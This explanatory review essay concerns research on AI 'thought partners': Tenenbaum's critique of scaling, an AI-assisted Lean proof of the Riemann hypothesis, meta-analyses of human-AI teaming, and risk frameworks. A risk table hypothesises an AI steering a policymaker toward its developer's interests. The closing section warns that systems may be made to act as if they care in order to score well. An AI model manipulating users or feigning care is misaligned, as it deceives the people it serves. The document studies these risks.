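In the *Daedalus* essay, Tenenbaum argues that the AI industry is building intelligence in the wrong order. Companies train systems to predict patterns in data and hope that world models, reasoning and social understanding will emerge. He would start with a system that models the world and chooses actions, and then add language to make it more flexible.

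Part of his argument comes from biology. Infants understand much about objects and people before they can talk, and mice find their way around and handle objects with brains about a thousand times smaller than ours. Neuroscientists also find that the brain's language system is distinct from the systems it uses for other thinking. This makes a strong case that human thought doesn't start with language, but a machine might still reach the same abilities by another route.

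Tenenbaum's evidence of uneven performance bears more directly on the premise that scaling does not deliver robust understanding. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on the AIME, a very hard math contest, but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got every AIME question right but scored less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Tenenbaum also cites a January 2025 study in which models that accept images could name the colours of stacked blocks but struggled to match people's judgments of whether the stack would stay up. An older Bayesian program predicts those judgments well by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions and simulating what happens next.

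These results apply only to the models tested, and a newer model may fix any particular failure. The broader worry is that a model can succeed at a hard task and still fail at an easier one. A user who has watched a model solve contest problems would reasonably trust it with arithmetic for nine-year-olds, and that trust could be misplaced.

Tenenbaum calls scaling "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", and admits that his own approach is much less developed. He writes that wherever Bayesian models predict human reasoning very well, scientists have written at least part of the code. The MSA is meant to remove this dependence on scientists, but he describes the results so far as preliminary.

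### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis changes

The best argument against needing an architecture like this is how far language models have come without one. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased version of its model Claude attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof found with Claude.

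Few people expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), within a day volunteers had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

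*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of thinking through the problem with Claude. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. By his account, Claude then supplied dozens of steps that astonished him and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

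The proof shows that language models can reason coherently about problems well beyond their training examples, at least in mathematics. It therefore rules out one reading of the premise about scaling, that they are generally unable to do so. Nobody had written a proof for Claude to imitate, and an argument of this length fails if its parts contradict each other.

Claude still relied on explicit structure, since it worked in Lean, a formal language whose rules it could not change. Llama does something similar in the MSA when it writes a program that WebPPL runs. But Lean rejects invalid proofs, whereas WebPPL will run a model of canoe racing even if the model is bad.

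This difference affects how far the success is likely to extend to other tasks. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test". Williams speculates that models may solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A checker can verify a proof, but none can certify that a tutor has correctly identified a pupil's misconception. There are partial tests, such as whether the pupil gets the next problem right, so training might improve this ability too, but the proof is not evidence either way. It also doesn't contradict Tenenbaum's point about unevenness, since his examples already paired brilliant mathematics with failures on easy tasks.

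People may still be unable to follow the reasoning. Four days after the announcement, Williams reported that the proof was too long, broad and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained ideas that mathematicians could use elsewhere. A similar difficulty had arisen in August, when Alpöge released a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude, on a problem in geometry. Quanta Magazine quotes the Stanford geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling it "so poorly written".

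AI is also helping people catch up. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide drafted with Claude and two other AI systems within two days of the announcement. It is unfinished and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it passed every check the next day.

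For now, mathematicians and Claude share the result more than the reasons for it, as a doctor does with a diagnostic program that is accurate but inscrutable. This is also a problem for advocates of explicit models, because a Lean proof is about as explicit as reasoning can be, and although every step can be inspected, 17 million lines are more than anyone can take in. The canoe-race programs are readable mainly because they are short and use ideas people already have, such as strength and effort. An MSA that wrote much larger models to handle harder questions could lose that readability.

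## Whether thinking with AI helps people

Most of the evidence on whether AI helps people think better comes from ordinary AI systems, such as image classifiers, chatbots and Microsoft's Copilot. None of these systems follows the proposed design, so the results are only indirect evidence for or against thought partners.

### Why the authors want interactive tests

Collins and colleagues think any evaluation of a thought partner must include some interaction with a person, whereas in a typical test of a language model, the model answers fixed questions and a grader compares the answers with a key. They want researchers to study the process as well as the final output, and to ask the people involved how the work went instead of relying only on an outside judge.

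"Building Machines that Learn and Think with People" gives the example of a 2024 study, also led by Collins, of mathematicians using language models. What people asked depended partly on their experience with chatbots. A fixed test can't detect this, because the examiner has already chosen the questions. The paper also suggests studying partnership through games, which are controlled but still allow rich patterns of thought.

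### Whether people and AI do better together

An experiment can compare a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. If the pair does better than the person alone, the AI has helped. Complementarity is a stricter standard, because the pair has to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (by 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (by 0.23).

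The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the pair 69%. In a bird identification task with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

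The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better partner working alone when choosing between set options (−0.27) and seemed to do better when creating something (+0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. Most of the uses the 2024 paper proposes for a thought partner, such as planning and brainstorming, are closer to creating. But only about 10% of the results came from creative tasks, and in over 95% of the systems the AI only gave input and the person made the final decision.

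The analysis also excluded tasks that neither partner could do alone, where a thought partner might be most valuable. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be an example, but there was no controlled comparison, so nobody knows whether Claude could have finished it without Alpöge's guidance.

Language models have not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also covered the AI alone, pairs scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation. The agents may also have made mistakes that went unnoticed, because the researchers checked only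 30 papers by hand at each stage.

### Whether people can learn when to trust AI

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 conclusion was too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments. Participants typically attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out which ones they had got right. Only 10 of the papers included feedback on the correct answers.

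The researchers then compared results with and without this feedback, and looked separately at systems that explained their advice. A positive *g* means the person and the AI did better together than either did alone.

| What participants received | Number of results | Estimated *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
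| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The clearest finding is the loss when people got explanations without feedback. The estimated gain when they got both rests on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No experiment varied whether participants got feedback, so the experiments that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that stronger conclusions need experiments that vary it. Their reanalysis gives a good reason to doubt that the losses are inevitable, but it doesn't show that training would turn them into gains.

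What people learn also matters. In three studies with data on individual judgments, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals. This reduces the loss, but people who always follow the AI can only match it, and to beat it they have to learn which cases it gets wrong.

These findings complicate the requirement "I understand you", because an explanation may make a system seem understandable without helping its user tell good advice from bad. WatChat's users can run their program again and see what happens, but someone planning a career with a chatbot may wait years to find out whether the advice was good. Asking the chatbot is no substitute for seeing the results. The psychologist Stefan Herzog warns in Max Planck Neuroscience's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) that its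 answers can be wrong and "do not constitute independent feedback".

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse accurate advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A test then gives a result that is four times as probable if the patient has the disease as if they don't. The odds are now 4 to 1, so the doctor should be 80% confident. An AI that has seen only the same test result also recommends the diagnosis. If the doctor mistakenly treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by four again, they become 16 to 1 and the doctor's confidence rises to 94%.

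The mistake can matter more when the disease is uncommon. If one patient in ten has it, the odds start at 1 to 9. Counting the test once gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance of disease. Counting it twice gives 16 to 9, or a 64% chance, so the doctor would wrongly conclude that the patient probably has the disease.

Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, use it to work out when AI advice helps. They define the value of some information, *v*, as how much it could reduce the expected cost of errors if someone used it perfectly. If *H* is what the person knows and *A* is the AI's advice, the advice adds

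*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

The actual benefit is this amount minus whatever is lost by combining the two badly. In the doctor's case, the advice adds nothing, so it can only do harm.

Whether the person alone, the AI alone, or the two together make the best decisions depends on how good the AI is and how much of its information the person already has. If the overlap is small, the pair does best until the AI becomes good enough to work alone. If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and the pair does best only with a stronger one. If the overlap is large, the best option is always the person alone or the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best as it improves, assuming that people don't get better at using it.

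These results come from a mathematical model, though Amin and colleagues also cite evidence that AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some situations. In a November 2026 WebWire press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, the researchers add that distrusting the AI slightly too much can partly cancel out the double counting. They suggest that interfaces could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt users to look for other sources.

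A thought partner with an explicit model of its user could do better by keeping track of what the doctor had already considered and pointing out when its advice rested on a test the doctor had already considered. CLIPS does something similar by not counting its own actions as evidence of what the user wants. This use of the approach is promising, but it would need testing with real doctors.

Research on human oversight of AI has also taken up the idea of complementarity. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), groups of raters without AI help correctly answered about 36% of the questions that an AI got wrong. With AI help, they correctly answered only about 21%.

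### Telling people that AI is a thought partner

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Microsoft researchers Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper approach, changing how people think about an existing AI system. In their experiment, 388 employees of the clothing company Gap worked in pairs and then alone, all with access to Microsoft Copilot.

In the first task, each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. The control group worked however they liked. The other pairs had to meet on a video call, discuss the plan aloud and ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. They averaged 10.7 points out of 22, and the control group averaged 15.6. Only 71 of the 97 video-call pairs handed in a plan, compared with 93 of the 97 control pairs. Many of the video-call pairs had trouble connecting or did not use Copilot together.

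The same group then had training that presented AI as a "thought partner". The trainers compared AI to a smart intern and had people practise refining their requests over several rounds. The control group had ordinary training in Copilot's features. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the control group 17.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

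The researchers also looked at perfect scores, after noticing how many people had one. In the "thought partner" group, 77% of responses were perfect, compared with 62% in the control group. This difference was statistically significant, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it:

- **Dropout.** In the "thought partner" group, 55% of people handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the control group. If the less able or more frustrated people gave up, the rest would look better even if the training did nothing. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, the training reduced the share of perfect scores by 10 percentage points.
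- **Timing.** The control group took part in the morning and the other group in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness alone is unlikely to explain the large gap in the first task, but they can't rule out other differences between the sessions.
- **AI grading.** GPT-4o-mini graded the work and gave 68% of the individual responses full marks, which left little room to detect improvement. On a sample that people also graded, it averaged 17.3 and they averaged 11.8. It also favoured longer documents, and adjusting for length removed a third of the gap in the first task.

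The training did not clearly change people's view of AI as a thought partner either. The "thought partner" group became more eager to explore and experiment with AI, but they may just have been recovering from a frustrating first task.

Even a clear result in favour of the training would not have supported the proposed design, because the experiment tested a way of using AI. Both groups used the same Copilot, and calling it a partner did not give it a better model of its user. The experiment found no reliable benefit from the label, and that a rigid procedure probably did harm.

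### Risks and the infrastructure around a partner

A one-day experiment can't show what years of thinking with AI might do to people. Oktar and colleagues sort the risks by whether they arise in a single conversation, through one person's long-term use, or across society. At each level they separate problems with how the AI performs from problems with how people use it.

| Level | Risk from the AI's performance | Risk from how people use it | Proposed remedies |
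|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Generic deliberation: it suggests diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | Credit assignment: nobody knows who is to blame for a joint misdiagnosis | Hand over to a person when the AI is likely to fail; keep logs; teach critical judgment |
| Individual | Manipulation: it steers a policymaker towards policies that benefit its developer | Cognitive atrophy: a doctor loses the ability to form diagnostic hypotheses | Teach users about developers' incentives; encourage competition; practise thinking alone |
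| Societal | Systemic fragility: an outage disrupts central banks that depend on it | Homogeneity of thought: officials all use one model and overlook local needs | Encourage competition between developers; maintain places where people think together |

The framework helps find risks that a test of accuracy would miss, but it does not measure how likely or serious they are. To detect cognitive atrophy, Oktar and colleagues suggest assessing professionals regularly, both with and without the AI. It would be a warning sign if a doctor's results with the AI kept improving while their unaided results got worse.

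The remedies have drawbacks. Detailed logs make it easier to see who contributed what, but they expose the private thinking of doctors and their employers. Efforts to keep people's opinions diverse could become a way of controlling thought. Access may also be unequal, because people who already have good human partners are likely to get good AI partners first.

Many of these remedies change what Collins and colleagues call infrastructure, meaning the rules, interfaces and workflows that determine when and how a person uses a thought partner. They ask, for example, whether the person or the machine should tackle a problem first. If doctors start to rely too heavily on a system, a hospital could send some cases to a doctor alone without rebuilding the system. Collins and colleagues report that methods for routing work this way have succeeded in simulations. They also recommend "cognitive forcing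 functions", which are features that make people think before they accept advice. An interface could ask for the doctor's diagnosis before it shows the AI's.

Such a feature might prevent blind copying, but it would not stop correlation neglect, because a doctor who has formed an independent opinion can still count the shared test twice. Feedback on past cases would instead help users learn when the AI tends to be wrong. The Gap experiment is also a reason for caution, because the procedure for its first task was infrastructure and seems to have made the work harder.

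Another concern is that some people use AI too little. Students and researchers in poorer communities may have less experience with chatbots and get less out of them. A rule that slows down everyone's use of AI could help people who trust it too much but discourage those who already avoid it.

### What long-term partnership requires

The best human partnerships last for years, like the one between the film director Steven Spielberg and the composer John Williams. Collins and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on long-term partnership that cognitive science mostly models short encounters with a single goal. Existing models can infer what someone wants, choose words to inform them or divide up a task efficiently. They can't yet explain how a mentor helps a junior colleague over several years without embarrassing them, or how two researchers develop a private vocabulary for their shared ideas.

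People also stay in partnerships for reasons other than efficiency, such as enjoying the work, learning from each other or feeling that the arrangement is fair. Collins and colleagues want experiments to measure whether people found working together respectful, dignified and fair. They cite early attempts to model some of these considerations, such as what makes a game fun or how to act with empathy as well as efficiency.

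They then ask whether an AI that meets its user's expectations and makes up for the user's limitations would deserve to be called a partner. Human partners may value a collaboration partly because each sees the other as a person who could leave but has chosen to stay. They may try to understand each other because they believe the other has "a mind worthy of being understood", whether or not this helps with the work. If partnership depends on this belief, an AI will not become a partner just by getting better at inferring its user's goals.

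The 2024 paper warns against encouraging that belief where it isn't justified. It cites ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot from the 1960s, and the danger that users will read intentions into a program's replies. It also raises the concern that society might come to value human intelligence less in the long run. It calls for a clear line between people and machines, and notes that even word choice matters, because "teammate" implies an equal footing that "tool" does not.

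Calling a system a "partner" carries some of the same risk, as does telling employees to think of Copilot as a smart intern. The measures proposed in 2026 could add to the problem. Developers who try to maximise how respected or valued users feel may find that the easiest way is to make the system act as if it cares about them. The system could then score well as a long-term partner because of what the 2024 paper warned about.

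The two papers are compatible if "partner" means something narrower for machines than for people. A machine could meet the 2024 definition without being a person, much as a chess program can be an opponent without caring whether it wins. Its designers could tell users this, and users could then decide how much a long collaboration with it is worth to them.
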